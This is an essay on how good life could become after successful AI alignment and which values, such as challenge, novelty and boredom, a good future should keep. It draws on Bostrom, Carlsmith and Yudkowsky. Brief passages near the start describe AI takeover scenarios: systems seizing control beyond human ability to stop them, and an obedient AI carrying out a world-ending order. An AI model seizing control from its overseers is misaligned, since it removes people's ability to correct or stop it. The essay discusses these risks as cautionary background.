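# How much better life could become if AI alignment succeeds, and which values a good future should keep

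## What the question is, and the ideas it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want of them. Most writing on the subject deals with what a very capable system might do if its goals came out wrong. Less has been written about what happens if researchers solve the problem and machines far more capable than any person work reliably for people. Hunger, disease and drudgery might then disappear. The question is how much better life could get after that, and what it should still have in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) asked the first part of this question in *Letter from Utopia*: "The good life: just how good could it be?"

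That line contains three questions. Is much better experience possible? Would it be good? Would an aligned future contain it? People who disagree about the future are often answering different ones.

Possibility concerns what minds can be like. An altered brain, or a mind running on a computer, might have experiences far richer or more pleasant than any so far. It may also be that the best possible experiences are only slightly better than the best moments people already have, or that the pleasure fades as people get used to it. In Bostrom's letter, an imagined future self assures the present reader that "My existence breaks no law of nature". This claim comes from a piece of fiction, so it needs evidence from psychology and neuroscience before anyone relies on it.

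Even if such experience is possible, whether it would be good is a separate, ethical question. Most parents would refuse a drug that made them ecstatic but indifferent to their own children, even though life on it would feel better. Their refusal might come partly from prejudice against the unfamiliar and partly from a correct sense of what makes a life worth having.

The question also calls for a forecast, because a society could have the means to give people extraordinarily good lives, and good reasons to do so, and still not do it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or a threat to order, much as almost every country now bans most recreational drugs. The paper also divides the prospects for the future into Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-worthless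 future this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids one. Successful alignment would increase Surviving a great deal but might increase Flourishing much less.

So a person can consistently believe that bliss beyond anything known is possible, that it would be wonderful, and that people will probably use their new powers for something else.

### What alignment success would mean

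Alignment succeeds if advanced AI reliably does what the people it serves intend and does not seize control. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe what seizing control would mean in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. AI systems pursuing goals would run things on Earth in the sense that humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much chance as a private citizen has against the US military.

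Nobody had achieved alignment by late 2026, so any claim about life after success is conditional on achieving it. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, said in lectures that November that the existing fixes were "promising but partial". He put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

The phrase "does what people want" is ambiguous. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), a blogger's map of where AI could lead, distinguishes intent alignment from value alignment. An intent-aligned system follows its operator and takes only actions the operator would approve of, while a value-aligned system follows an impersonal set of values regardless of who gives the orders. On this map, the outcome of intent alignment depends heavily on how many superintelligent systems there are, because their operators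 hold the power. One such system leads to a world state, and a few lead to a narrow concentration of power. Value alignment leads directly to a singleton, a single agent that has the final say over the world.

Intent alignment does not guarantee that humanity survives. Borretti's map includes a branch in which a perfectly obedient AI ends the world because its operator ordered something that ends the world, or ordered something respectable, such as research on dangerous pathogens, that went wrong. Asking how good life could become therefore also requires assuming that people survive the orders they give to AI.

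We also need to specify which people an AI should be aligned with. Jessica Dai's essay "The Artificiality of Alignment", which Belshaw excerpts and discusses in *AIs and alignment with human values*, quotes Bostrom telling the *New York Times* that alignment means making AI systems "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". Dai responds by asking who "we" are, and answers that it is private companies, above all OpenAI. Her complaint about the definition seems fair, because a system could serve its builders flawlessly while most of humanity had no say in its purpose.

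On the intent reading, then, success leaves the choice of future to people but doesn't determine what they choose. They might choose extraordinarily good lives, a richer version of the present, or something worse than either.

Under the value reading, a machine that acts on good values would presumably choose well by itself, but somebody would first have to pick those values or trust the machine to work them out. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum of what people hope for after AI matches human abilities, calls the second option preference extrapolation and describes two forms of it. One central process could look for what humanity's values have in common, or separate processes could extend each person's preferences and then settle the disagreements by compromise. Both forms require an AI that can extract what people care about without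 distorting it, and extrapolate it without adding values of its own. Such an AI might spare people some hard thinking, but they would still need some idea of what a good answer looks like to tell whether the process had worked. The question of which values to keep therefore arises on either reading. The intent reading assumes less, and the definition of success above uses it.

### Three accounts of what makes a life go well

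Wellbeing is whatever makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Philosophers have three main accounts of it. According to hedonism, it consists only of good conscious experience and the absence of bad experience. According to desire theory, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call preference-satisfactionism, it is getting what one wants, in some suitable sense of "wants". According to objective-list theory, certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, make a life better whether or not the person wants them.

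The choice between these theories usually makes no practical difference. Suppose a treatment cures a woman's painful illness. A hedonist approves because her pain stops, a desire theorist because the woman badly wanted it to stop, and an objective-list theorist because the woman can see her friends again, go back to work, and read for an hour without losing track.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is an accident of present circumstances. People mostly help one another with health, money and education, which are useful for nearly any purpose. Most of the objective goods people say they want also make them feel better.

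Suppose a man is blissfully happy, mostly because he believes that his friends love him and that his research has saved thousands of lives. In fact, his friends are paid actors, and his research is nonsense that everyone around him has agreed to praise. He will never find out. A hedonist who is sure that the bliss will last has to say that his life is going very well. An objective-list theorist will say that it is much poorer than he thinks, since he has neither friendship nor achievement and knows very little about his own situation. The desire theorist's verdict depends on what the man wanted. If he wanted to be loved, his desire is unmet, however he feels. If he only ever wanted to feel loved, he got what he wanted, and the desire theorist agrees with the hedonist.

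At present it takes an elaborate conspiracy to produce a life like that, but a very advanced civilisation could produce such lives in bulk and design the beings who lead them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss with no real autonomy or growth. If objective-list theory is right, that future has lost almost everything of value. They also warn that if people fill the future with striving, understanding, art and company, and hedonism turns out to be true, they will have made a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported far more bliss. A third possibility, which gets less attention, is a future of beings who have every preference satisfied but feel hardly anything.

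The three views agree on more than these cases suggest. As Moorhouse and MacAskill describe it, the objective-list view keeps good experience as a good and adds others. Desire theorists can value enjoyment too, because nearly everyone wants to enjoy life. So all three camps can accept that more enjoyment is an improvement if nothing else changes. They disagree about whether enjoyment is enough, and about how much friendship or truth one should give up to get more of it.

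### The future to beat

To say how much better life could become, we need a baseline, and the present is too low a one. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that millions of children still die every year of easily preventable diseases, and that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery. Ending both would be an immense gain, but it would show very little about how good life can become.

A more demanding comparison is a future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, nobody suffers needlessly, and there are many different groups and cultures to join. Science and technology keep advancing without putting the world in danger. People settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war. The natural world has recovered, and Earth is an unspoiled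 paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

Most people would readily accept that future, so it makes a good baseline. "Very large gains" means gains beyond it. Curing cancer or ending poverty would not count, because common-sense utopia as described already includes most of what either would achieve. This standard is well above what most public discussion considers. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, the leaders of AI companies mostly stay within a "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus, which does not address harder matters such as who governs afterwards, or what happens to goods like status that one person can gain only at another's expense.

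The baseline is imprecise because "wonderfully happy" doesn't specify how happy. The sensible reading is happiness on a scale people already know, perhaps a very good week by present standards that lasts a lifetime. If the phrase covered any degree of happiness, however high, then by definition nothing could be happier than common-sense utopia, and the question would disappear.

The size of a future population differs from the quality of its members' lives. A hundred billion people is roughly twelve times the present population, and a civilisation spread across the galaxy could be enormously larger. On some moral views, size alone would make the future vastly better. But it would not improve any one person's experience, and how good that experience can become is a separate question. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who care about both size and quality, argue that even common-sense utopia may fall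 far short of what was possible.

### How the discussion developed

Bostrom wrote the first version of his letter around 2006 and published it in April 2008. From that December to late January 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, published a series of blog posts on what he called fun theory, the study of what would keep life worth living once its hardships are gone. He was answering an old complaint that writers cannot describe a heaven or a utopia where anyone would want to live, which LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page illustrates from George Orwell. Bostrom's best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), dealt with how AI might go wrong. Bostrom (2024) returned to the hopeful case in *Deep Utopia*, which imagines a "solved world" where no practical task needs human effort and people can reshape human nature, and asks what the point of living would then be. Forethought's "Better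 Futures" series, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, followed in 2025 and turned to strategy, arguing that there is more room to improve the futures in which humanity survives than to raise the odds of survival. In 2026 people new to the discussion took up the question. In June the newsletter Existential Hope began asking writers from outside the AI world what future with AI they would want, starting with Huang, in *Beyond optimization*. In September Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, argued that averting apocalypse is not enough and called for a utopianism of "humility and hope". The journalist Kelsey Piper, in "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?", found little for most people to look forward to in the world futurists were offering, even with economic output up a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Hanania, in *Humans Were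 Never in Control*, replied in November that Piper's essay had annoyed him.

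## The view that life could be far better than its best moments so far

Imagined futures can disappoint because people fill them with improved versions of what they already have. Medieval Europeans dreamed of Cockaigne, a land where everyone stayed young and could have as much food and sex as they liked. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* points out that a medieval peasant would probably think one of today's rich countries was Cockaigne. Yet people in rich countries still grow old and can easily list what is wrong with where they live. Today's utopias might look just as modest to someone from a much better world.

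The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Actually possible*, quotes Bostrom's example of the same mistake. In it, the great apes consider whether to evolve into humans and list "a lot of bananas" among the advantages. They would have been right about the bananas but missed nearly everything that humans care about, because no ape could have thought to list a novel or a wedding.

Carlsmith calls a utopia concrete when it describes specific lives on a human scale. Most literary utopias are concrete. They describe people much like those alive today who, for example, hold property in common or have freer sexual customs. A friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day is another example. Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion free and happy people, is also fairly concrete. Carlsmith worries that such futures are too small and familiar, so people who picture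 them will badly underestimate what is available. Cold Takes' *Visualizing Utopia* objects instead that a utopia specific enough to prescribe everyone's daily activities sounds totalitarian.

Carlsmith calls a utopia sublime when its description stresses that people today cannot understand it. Such a description avoids the apes' mistake but may give people nothing to want. He compares two accounts of heaven. In one, angels sing hymns and the dead see their families again. The other is eternal union with God in perfect love, which no finite mind can grasp. Someone who dislikes hymns may not want the first. Hardly anyone would object to the second, but it is hard to look forward to.

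He takes a middle approach between the two, starting from the best moments people have actually experienced and asking what lies further in the same direction.

### From the best moments to better ones

Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is written in the voice of the reader's possible future self, who asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, such as a conversation on a terrace at night or a prayer that felt heard. Within an hour the "soot" of ordinary life has settled on it, and soon the reader can hardly recall how good it was. The future self claims that his own life is far better than such a moment would be even if it lasted. He writes that the moment is no closer to his life than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. He says people can reach such a life by using technology to live longer, enlarge their minds, and rebuild their brains for more pleasure, though he advises increasing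 pleasure slowly because every emotion has a function.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) makes a similar claim in *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival. He regards a world without agony and injustice as only a lower bound on how good life could be, and says that no one in the sciences or humanities has found an upper bound. He takes life's best moments as a hint of what is possible, and suggests that descendants with aeons to explore might discover whole new categories of value, "Music we lack the ears to hear."

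*Music we lack the ears to hear*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces that last phrase from Bostrom's letter back to Stanisław Lem's 1961 novel *Solaris*, where it describes processes on an alien planet that human scientists study but never understand. The image therefore also suits the less hopeful view that people may never understand some things. Ord's point that no upper bound is known is weak evidence by itself, since hardly anyone has looked for one.

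Carlsmith does more to turn the hint into an argument. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Some people have had moments far better than ordinary life, and human brains produced them.
2. A human brain is a small physical system. It has some 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts, and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most.
3. Small changes to the chemistry or structure of brains already make a great difference to the quality of life.
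4. So brains, or similar physical systems, that differed from present ones by much more could probably reach much better states.

Carlsmith's argument assumes only that peak experiences move the brain in a direction people care about, and that physical systems can move further in that direction. It doesn't require the experiences to reveal any hidden truth about the universe.

People report moments of extraordinary happiness often enough that nobody seriously doubts they happen. Carlsmith treats them as close to proof that life can be at least as good as the best experience any human has had. They do show that a moment can be that good, but it is an inference that a whole life could be, because some moments may depend on what came before them. For example, a climber enjoys the view from a summit partly because of the climb, and someone who lived there might stop looking at it.

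Measurements of the brain's signal speed and power use support the claim that physics leaves a great deal of room for larger and faster brains. For example, light travels about a million times faster than a nerve signal. Whether a larger or faster brain could also feel much better is a further question that these measurements can't settle.

There is good evidence that brain chemistry affects how good life feels, since a drug or a bout of depression can transform an evening while the room and the company stay the same. The evidence about brain structure is much weaker. Carlsmith points to the series from ants to mice to monkeys to humans, in which modest changes in architecture and cell count made an enormous difference, but that difference is in what the animals can do and understand. Nobody knows how a mouse's best moment compares with a human's, and a dog whose owner has just come home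 after a month away may be about as happy as any person ever gets. The series shows that bigger brains open up new kinds of experience, such as music and jokes, but not that they make pleasure itself more intense.

Carlsmith slightly overstates the conclusion when he writes that we "basically know" the best human experiences are nowhere near the limit. It is an inference, and "probably" seems fair. Evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best state they can reach were also the best that any arrangement of matter could reach. But the four steps are as consistent with a ceiling slightly above the human one as with a ceiling a thousand times higher. We could only distinguish between the two with evidence about how intense experience gets and what limits it.

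### Whether more capacity means more value

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. The general capacities are healthspan (the time one stays healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Starting from what people already want, and setting aside feasibility, cost and the effects on society, he argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, though others would be wretched, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman.

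Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when asked whether living that long would be worth it if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and give up smoking, alcohol and stress, 64 per cent said yes. It makes little sense to want a longer life only when it comes with restrictions. Bostrom suspects that the first question invites people to show that they have come to terms with death, while the second feels more like a practical choice. He may well be right. But the survey is evidence that people want more years of roughly the life they know, and it provides little evidence about whether they want experiences far better than any they have had.

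His argument about cognition applies more directly to those. People with a gift for music usually work harder at it than people with no ear for it. An extra hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a better ear doesn't seem to lose value in this way as a musician improves. If improvements stay valuable up to the level of the most gifted people alive, it would be odd for them to stop being valuable just beyond it.

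This is a good reason not to assume that the human maximum is the right amount, but the evidence for it is thin. Bostrom says that it rests on anecdote and his own observation, and he notes in a footnote that the gifted may have become gifted because they wanted it so much. Wanting more of a capacity also doesn't show that having more of it makes life better. A violinist's appetite for practice does not show that her life goes better than her tone-deaf neighbour's, and she may no longer be able to sit through the school concert that he enjoys. Bostrom answers that a person who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. Some people do, but others become harder to please as their taste develops.

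He is more careful about emotion than his letter suggests. He takes no firm stand on whether posthuman levels of pleasure are possible. Humans as they are now may be unable to exceed a certain level of happiness without becoming manic, although an experience that would overwhelm a person might be merely "spicy" to a mind built differently. He is confident that most people are so much less happy than the happiest humans that even reaching that level would exceed their dreams. If the more ambitious claims are false, this one still implies a large gain over the present for most people, but a much smaller gain over common-sense utopia, where everyone is already wonderfully happy.

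Bostrom also offers an argument from ignorance, in which he imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon. It seems reasonable to suppose that so much land contains something valuable. The range of lives open to posthumans is likewise far larger than the range open to humans, so there is little reason to think the best ones all lie in the small part already explored. This is a persuasive reason to explore. But the tribe knows what it needs, and timber from over the ridge will burn just as well in the valley. It is less clear that what lies outside the human range would be of any use to people with human concerns.

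### Whether people could care about such heights

Carlsmith thinks his view is most likely to be wrong about what humans can value. Even if there are as many extraordinary forms of consciousness as he supposes, humans may be unable to value anything very different in depth and intensity from what they have now.

A man might want to see his daughters grow up, keep his garden going and beat his brother at backgammon. If someone described to him the ecstasies of a mind the size of a planet, he might understand the description as well as anyone could and still say that it has nothing to do with him. A hedonist can answer that the ecstasy would be good for him whatever he thinks of it now. On a desire theory, his indifference matters a great deal, unless he would want the ecstasy once he knew what it was like.

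Bostrom thinks people might well come to want such things. Children cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, and present humans may be similarly unable to appreciate feelings they have never had. Carlsmith similarly guesses that a person who really understood utopia would recognise in it what moved them when they first encountered love or beauty.

However, growing up changes what people want as well as teaching them what there is to want. An adult may tell a child that love is worth it and that the child will understand one day, and a heroin addict can say much the same about heroin. Both speak from experience, but heroin has corrupted the addict's judgment. Bostrom grants that even if everyone best placed to judge a thing approved of it, that would not prove it valuable, and he describes his argument as one that new information could overturn.

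One way to tell love from heroin is to look at the rest of the person's life. Someone in love generally still cares about her friends and work, and can explain what is good about her situation in terms her earlier self would have accepted. Many moderate enhancements, such as learning to hear harmonies that were previously noise, would probably pass this test, but nobody can say whether becoming a mind the size of a planet would.

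*Music we lack the ears to hear* suggests a different complaint, that there may be something greedy about reaching for ever greater experience. Perhaps there is, but greed is a fault in the person who wants the experience, and it doesn't make the experience worse to have.

### Whether the person who changed would be the one who benefits

One objection to radical enhancement is that it might replace people with happier successors. Bostrom takes this objection seriously and illustrates it with Joe Bloggs, who agrees that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. Bloggs still need not want to become Haydn, because he would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, and would no longer exist.

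Bostrom replies that becoming posthuman need not involve such losses. He lists conditions under which the case that a person would survive the change is strongest. The changes add capacities without removing any, they happen gradually, and the person freely and competently chooses each one. She can still sometimes use her old abilities. She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and the transformation makes sense as part of her life story. Bostrom doesn't think every condition has to hold, because nobody applies so strict a standard to emigration or religious conversion.

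Bostrom then compares enhancement to growing up. An adult can think far better than she could as a baby, has different emotions, and remembers almost nothing of that time. She has also lost some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. If a loose standard of identity makes her the same person she was as a baby, an enhanced human could also remain the same person. Under a strict standard, the baby no longer exists, yet nobody considers it a misfortune for a baby to grow up. Bostrom therefore argues that the size of the change is no objection to enhancement.

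Another version of the worry is about kinds of creature rather than individuals. A clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron, so perhaps what is good for humans is to flourish as humans. Bostrom answers that people's interests, unlike plants', depend on what they care about. A farmer has reason to tend her crops while she farms, but that gives her no reason to remain a farmer. Similarly, a reason to flourish as humans while we are human need not be a reason to remain human.

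The comparison with childhood shows that so great a change need not be bad for the person who undergoes it. It is less reassuring for a particular adult, because a baby has no marriage or unfinished work to lose. Bostrom discusses a Mr Bloggs, whose deepest commitment is to his wife, and she wants above all that he not become posthuman. Bostrom concedes that the change might be bad for Bloggs overall, and treats him as a special case.

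Such cases might be quite common. In Bostrom's sketch of the early stages of enhancement, which he says would improve a life "by any reasonable criteria", the enhanced person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends and finds new ones who discuss more serious things, even though the person's abilities are still within the normal human range. Someone who thought a thousand times faster than her husband might keep every promise to him and still find it very hard to have dinner with him. Whether she keeps her relationships depends partly on whether the people she loves change along with her, and they may not want to.

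These losses are a much stronger objection to transforming people who already have lives than to creating new people who live this way from the start. A child born with such capacities would have no earlier self to lose and no old friends to leave behind. The future self in Bostrom's letter speaks for children not yet born and artificial persons as well as for the reader, and Ord writes mainly about descendants.

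## Fun theory: enjoyment needs challenge, novelty and other people

Bostrom and Carlsmith argue that experience could be far better than anything people have known, but they write much less about what people would do from day to day. Yudkowsky's fun theory starts with daily life. He wanted a future that people would still enjoy once they had got used to it.

Yudkowsky had in mind George Orwell's complaint, quoted on LessWrong, that the Christian heaven, as writers usually portray it, "would attract nobody". Writers either called it indescribable or offered gold, precious stones and endless hymns. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky adds Orwell's view that the Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, are like the inhabitants of other utopias in being "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". They never quarrel, feel no passion, choose their mates on eugenic principles and seem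 rather glad to die.

A utopia could be a good place to live even if stories set there are dull. Storytellers have to keep giving their characters problems to hold an audience, but people may not need such trouble in their own lives. *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored every scene in the twenty most profitable films by which character won it, and found that the villain was usually ahead at the end.

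Yudkowsky thought the complaint mattered anyway, because people who can't imagine wanting to live in a future may not work for it, and opponents of longer lifespans often treat endless boredom as a decisive objection. He also saw no reason to accept a dreary future out of duty. According to LessWrong's summary of *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, no "external authority" says humanity's future should not be fun.

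### Better work instead of no work

*31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky's summary of the series for novelists and futurists, begins by suggesting that people test a utopia by imagining a typical day for someone who has been adapting to it for a while, rather than the moment they first hear the good news. An exhausted peasant will be overjoyed to learn that he never has to work again, but two months later he may not be having much fun. The test also catches activities that people feel they ought to enjoy. For example, if religious people have a duty to love singing hymns, those in heaven can't say that it has become tedious.

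*High Challenge* (2008) examines the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Games also take effort, so players will want a program that helps when they get stuck. One programmer is then making the game harder while another makes it easier, and it would be simpler to make it easy from the start. Yudkowsky follows this reasoning until the player is staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". He concludes that people should try to get rid of low-quality work and make room for better work. For example, a nurse might be delighted to stop doing paperwork but still want to care for patients.

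Yudkowsky doesn't think challenge outranks everything else. If a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and a superintelligence offers her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because one patient's suffering matters more than her enjoyment of the research. But then she needs something else to do, and for the long run he recommends goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve.

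He puts this in terms of dimensions. A snapshot of the world has three dimensions, and a history adds time as a fourth. "Nobody has cancer" describes a snapshot, while "she taught herself the cello" describes a history. One reader replied that memories are physically part of the snapshot, so a snapshot might capture everything valuable about the past. On that view, false memories of practising the cello would be as good as having practised it, so anyone who thinks the practice itself matters has to value histories.

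Yudkowsky thinks it matters whether a challenge is real. In a running race, he wants the other runners to be real, the result to be open, and the winner to have used her own skill instead of pressing a button marked "Win". He also wants a conscious being to experience the race. He concedes that runners didn't design their own leg muscles, so their strength is not entirely theirs. When readers pointed out that nobody designed their own brain either, he answered that one contest can be purer than another even if none is perfectly pure.

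### How novelty can last

If people keep learning, old challenges become easy. Yudkowsky begins *Complex Novelty* (2008) with a scene from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* that horrifies him. Peer, a man who exists as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and is perfectly content, because he has altered himself to find carving fascinating. He has already written more than three hundred comic operas, made discoveries in group theory and studied the brain for 67 years. Yudkowsky objects that the latest table leg teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the earlier ones. He also reads the scene as a future in which people have used up everything worth doing. That may be a misreading, since Peer's software changes his hobbies at random, but the table leg teaches him nothing new either way.

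Yudkowsky contrasts it with the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one learns from it that a sequence of moves can make one limited change with few side effects, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but it offers less to learn. As he puts it, "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun". A larger cube offers a little more to learn.

Yudkowsky argues that greater intelligence opens up more fun, even though cleverer minds learn faster and so use up each source of novelty sooner. Enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. If Peer made himself less intelligent so that table legs kept surprising him, he would put other problems out of reach, just as a chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. As a mind learns, some problems become trivial, but others that were impossible become solvable. A person who has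 solved the cube, for example, is better placed to invent group theory. A larger or better-designed brain would extend the range further.

The number of problems a mind can represent grows roughly as 2ᴺ, where N is its size in bits. Yudkowsky argues that even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as N², there would still be more than anyone could bear to work through at a fixed level of intelligence. This is plausible, but to establish it we would also need to know how many enjoyable problems there are to begin with and how quickly a mind gets through them.

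Yudkowsky then asks whether deep insights might run out, and considers a problem about Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. For each number of internal states, the "busy beaver" is the machine that runs longest before it stops. The longest runs for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps, and no single program can calculate the answer for every size. He takes this to suggest that larger machines keep showing new kinds of behaviour that nobody could deduce from the smaller ones. He calls the argument suggestive but inconclusive, and admits that a person might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines. The argument gives good reason to think there will always be more to learn, but less reason to think people will care to learn it.

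Yudkowsky also thinks intelligence has to grow at the right pace. A mind that learned for centuries without growing would fill up with disconnected memories, and one that grew too fast could not absorb its new abilities. A person would have to leave each level of intelligence after trying only a tiny fraction of what it offered. He finds this sad, and thinks a better world needs about this much tragedy and no more.

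None of this solves a problem that one reader raised. If people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, anyone who still learned group theory the slow way would be pretending that the fast way didn't exist. Only an insight new to the whole of civilisation would count as a real discovery, and there may not be enough natural problems for everyone. The reader didn't see why solving another made-up mathematical problem was any better than carving another table leg.

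The problem seems less serious for skills that people enjoy using. A child learning to ride a bicycle doesn't mind that billions of people can already do it, and afterwards she can ride to the beach. The problem is harder to answer for the pleasure of finding something out. In "Eutopia is Scary", Yudkowsky imagines a society that has abolished textbooks and considers it rude to discuss science in public, for the same reason that people don't give away the ending of a film. He included this because it offended him, and then found himself half persuaded. The rule would be monstrous while people were still dying of diseases that a textbook could help cure, so it is worth considering only when nothing urgent depends on what people know.

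### How long a life could keep improving

Yudkowsky wants each person's life to keep getting better, in ways they look forward to but can't predict exactly. His reason is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to drift back towards its earlier level. People could try to delete that tendency, but in *Continuous Improvement* (2009) he hesitates because good events may be good partly by comparison with less good ones, and because deleting adaptation comes close to deleting boredom. He therefore asks whether a person's circumstances could improve fast enough to stay ahead of adaptation.

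In one example, he assumes that the value of a life grows as the cube of brain size and that people insist on a 2 per cent improvement every year.

1. If value grows by a factor of 1.02 a year, brain size has to grow by the cube root of 1.02, or about 0.66 per cent a year.
2. At that rate, a brain becomes ten times larger roughly every 350 years.
3. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which allows 80 tenfold increases.
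4. Eighty times 350 years is 28,000 years, after which there is no matter left to grow into.

The answer is too high even on these assumptions, because it starts from a brain of one atom. A human brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years. The calculation also assumes that one person gets the whole universe.

Most of the limit comes from the demand for a percentage increase. Yudkowsky bases this demand on Weber's law, the principle that people notice proportional rather than absolute differences. A paperback makes an empty bag noticeably heavier, but not a full suitcase. Larger minds might also form larger memories and need more room to store them. If people were satisfied with a fixed improvement each year, their minds could grow linearly. They could then live until the end of the universe, on many theories of how it ends, and still have room for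 children.

The cube is also a guess. The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. If a digital mind could feel more pleasure just by storing a larger number, improvement would need hardly any extra matter. A standard 64-bit number can reach about 10³⁰⁸, enough for nearly 7,500 years of improvement at 10 per cent a year. Yudkowsky doubts that pleasure works this way, because nobody knows what turns a pattern of bits into an experience. The calculation is best read as a warning about compound growth, since a person who needs each year to be better than the last by even a small fixed percentage will exhaust the universe's resources surprisingly soon.

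### People's own strength, and one another

*31 Laws of Fun* recommends asking what people in an imagined future can do for themselves, with their own minds and bodies or with tools they know how to build. Living there should make them more formidable than people are now. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and carved the flutes they played, but in many imagined futures people press buttons that do ever more wonderful things for reasons they don't understand.

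People should also shape their own futures. Yudkowsky's main proposal is therefore that a good world should work by stable rules that are the same for everyone, rather than have a powerful AI try to make lives go well by managing each one. People would choose the rules carefully at the start, and after that nobody would adjust individual lives. Suppose a woman opens a bakery. If an AI quietly sends her enough customers to keep her cheerful, she will never find out whether her bread is any good. Under stable rules the bakery can fail, although if the rules are decent the baker won't starve.

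This keeps effort connected to its results, and that connection also makes the running race worth winning. But people have to accept some disappointments that the AI could have prevented. The original choice of rules also becomes extremely important, because nothing will correct the effects of a bad rule in individual cases.

Most people dislike being overshadowed, and humans would have few important roles in a world full of far superior minds. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests either changing people so that they don't mind being unnecessary or keeping the superior minds well away from human activities. Yudkowsky thinks powerful AIs could probably be neither conscious nor meddlesome. Other humans can overshadow people too. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where a person had a fair chance of being the best at something and some real influence over what the band did. Someone who compares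 herself with billions of strangers has almost no chance of either.

Yet people also need one another to be difficult. Other minds are among the most complicated things we deal with, and we understand them partly by coming to feel some of what they feel. Yudkowsky therefore opposes artificially perfect romantic partners, which would remove one of the richest parts of life. He doesn't want people to be hopelessly lonely either. He thinks men and women are poorly matched to what they want in each other, and suggests reducing the mismatch just enough for people to resolve it themselves.

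Altering minds is far harder and more ethically fraught than altering surroundings, so Yudkowsky advises looking first for a change in surroundings and preferring small mental changes to large ones. This advice is in tension with "Complex Novelty", where the supply of fun depends on minds that keep growing. The two are compatible if the growth is slow enough, though ten thousand small changes would still add up to an enormous change in the person.

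### Why Yudkowsky wants to keep boredom

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) claims that losing any one of boredom, sympathy or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. Yudkowsky accepts some repetition, since it would be a disaster to get bored with breathing or with changing one's mind in response to evidence. But he thinks people ought to get bored with playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. He wants novelty between these extremes, where there is still something to learn.

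An intelligent agent would not necessarily get bored as humans do. It has to divide its time between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one, as a tourist with a week in a strange town does with restaurants. Yudkowsky argues that the tourist explores for the sake of better dinners. An ideal agent with a simple goal would search hard at first, then less and less as it stopped finding improvements, and then use the best method it had found over and over again. Humans began exploring for the same sort of reason, but evolution left them enjoying novelty for its own sake.

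He extends this argument in *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009). Suppose an AI has nearly every human value, including love, beauty and humour, but not boredom. Once it finds the best moment those values allow, it might repeat that moment for as long as the universe lasts, because each repeat would score as highly as the first and looking for a different moment would use up resources. More generally, according to LessWrong's summary of the essay, leaving out a single value could make the future dull, flat, pointless or empty.

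The argument combines a prediction about what the AI will do with a judgment about that behaviour. The prediction requires an AI that optimises very hard and a search that eventually stops finding better options. A commenter on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize* doubts that an agent with purely instrumental boredom would explore first and then settle into tedium, and gives expansion through the galaxy as a counterexample. This objection may hold for agents that still have room to expand, but it is less convincing for one that only has to replay a perfect evening.

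The judgment that endless repetition would be worthless doesn't follow from the prediction. A hedonist who values each moment separately may think the trillionth perfect evening is as good as the first, and one reader of "In Praise of Boredom" saw no reason not to choose pure pleasure once people had met their obligations to prevent suffering elsewhere. Even if losing boredom would empty the future of value, losing some other values would do less damage. Without the love of sport, for example, the future would be somewhat poorer but hardly empty.

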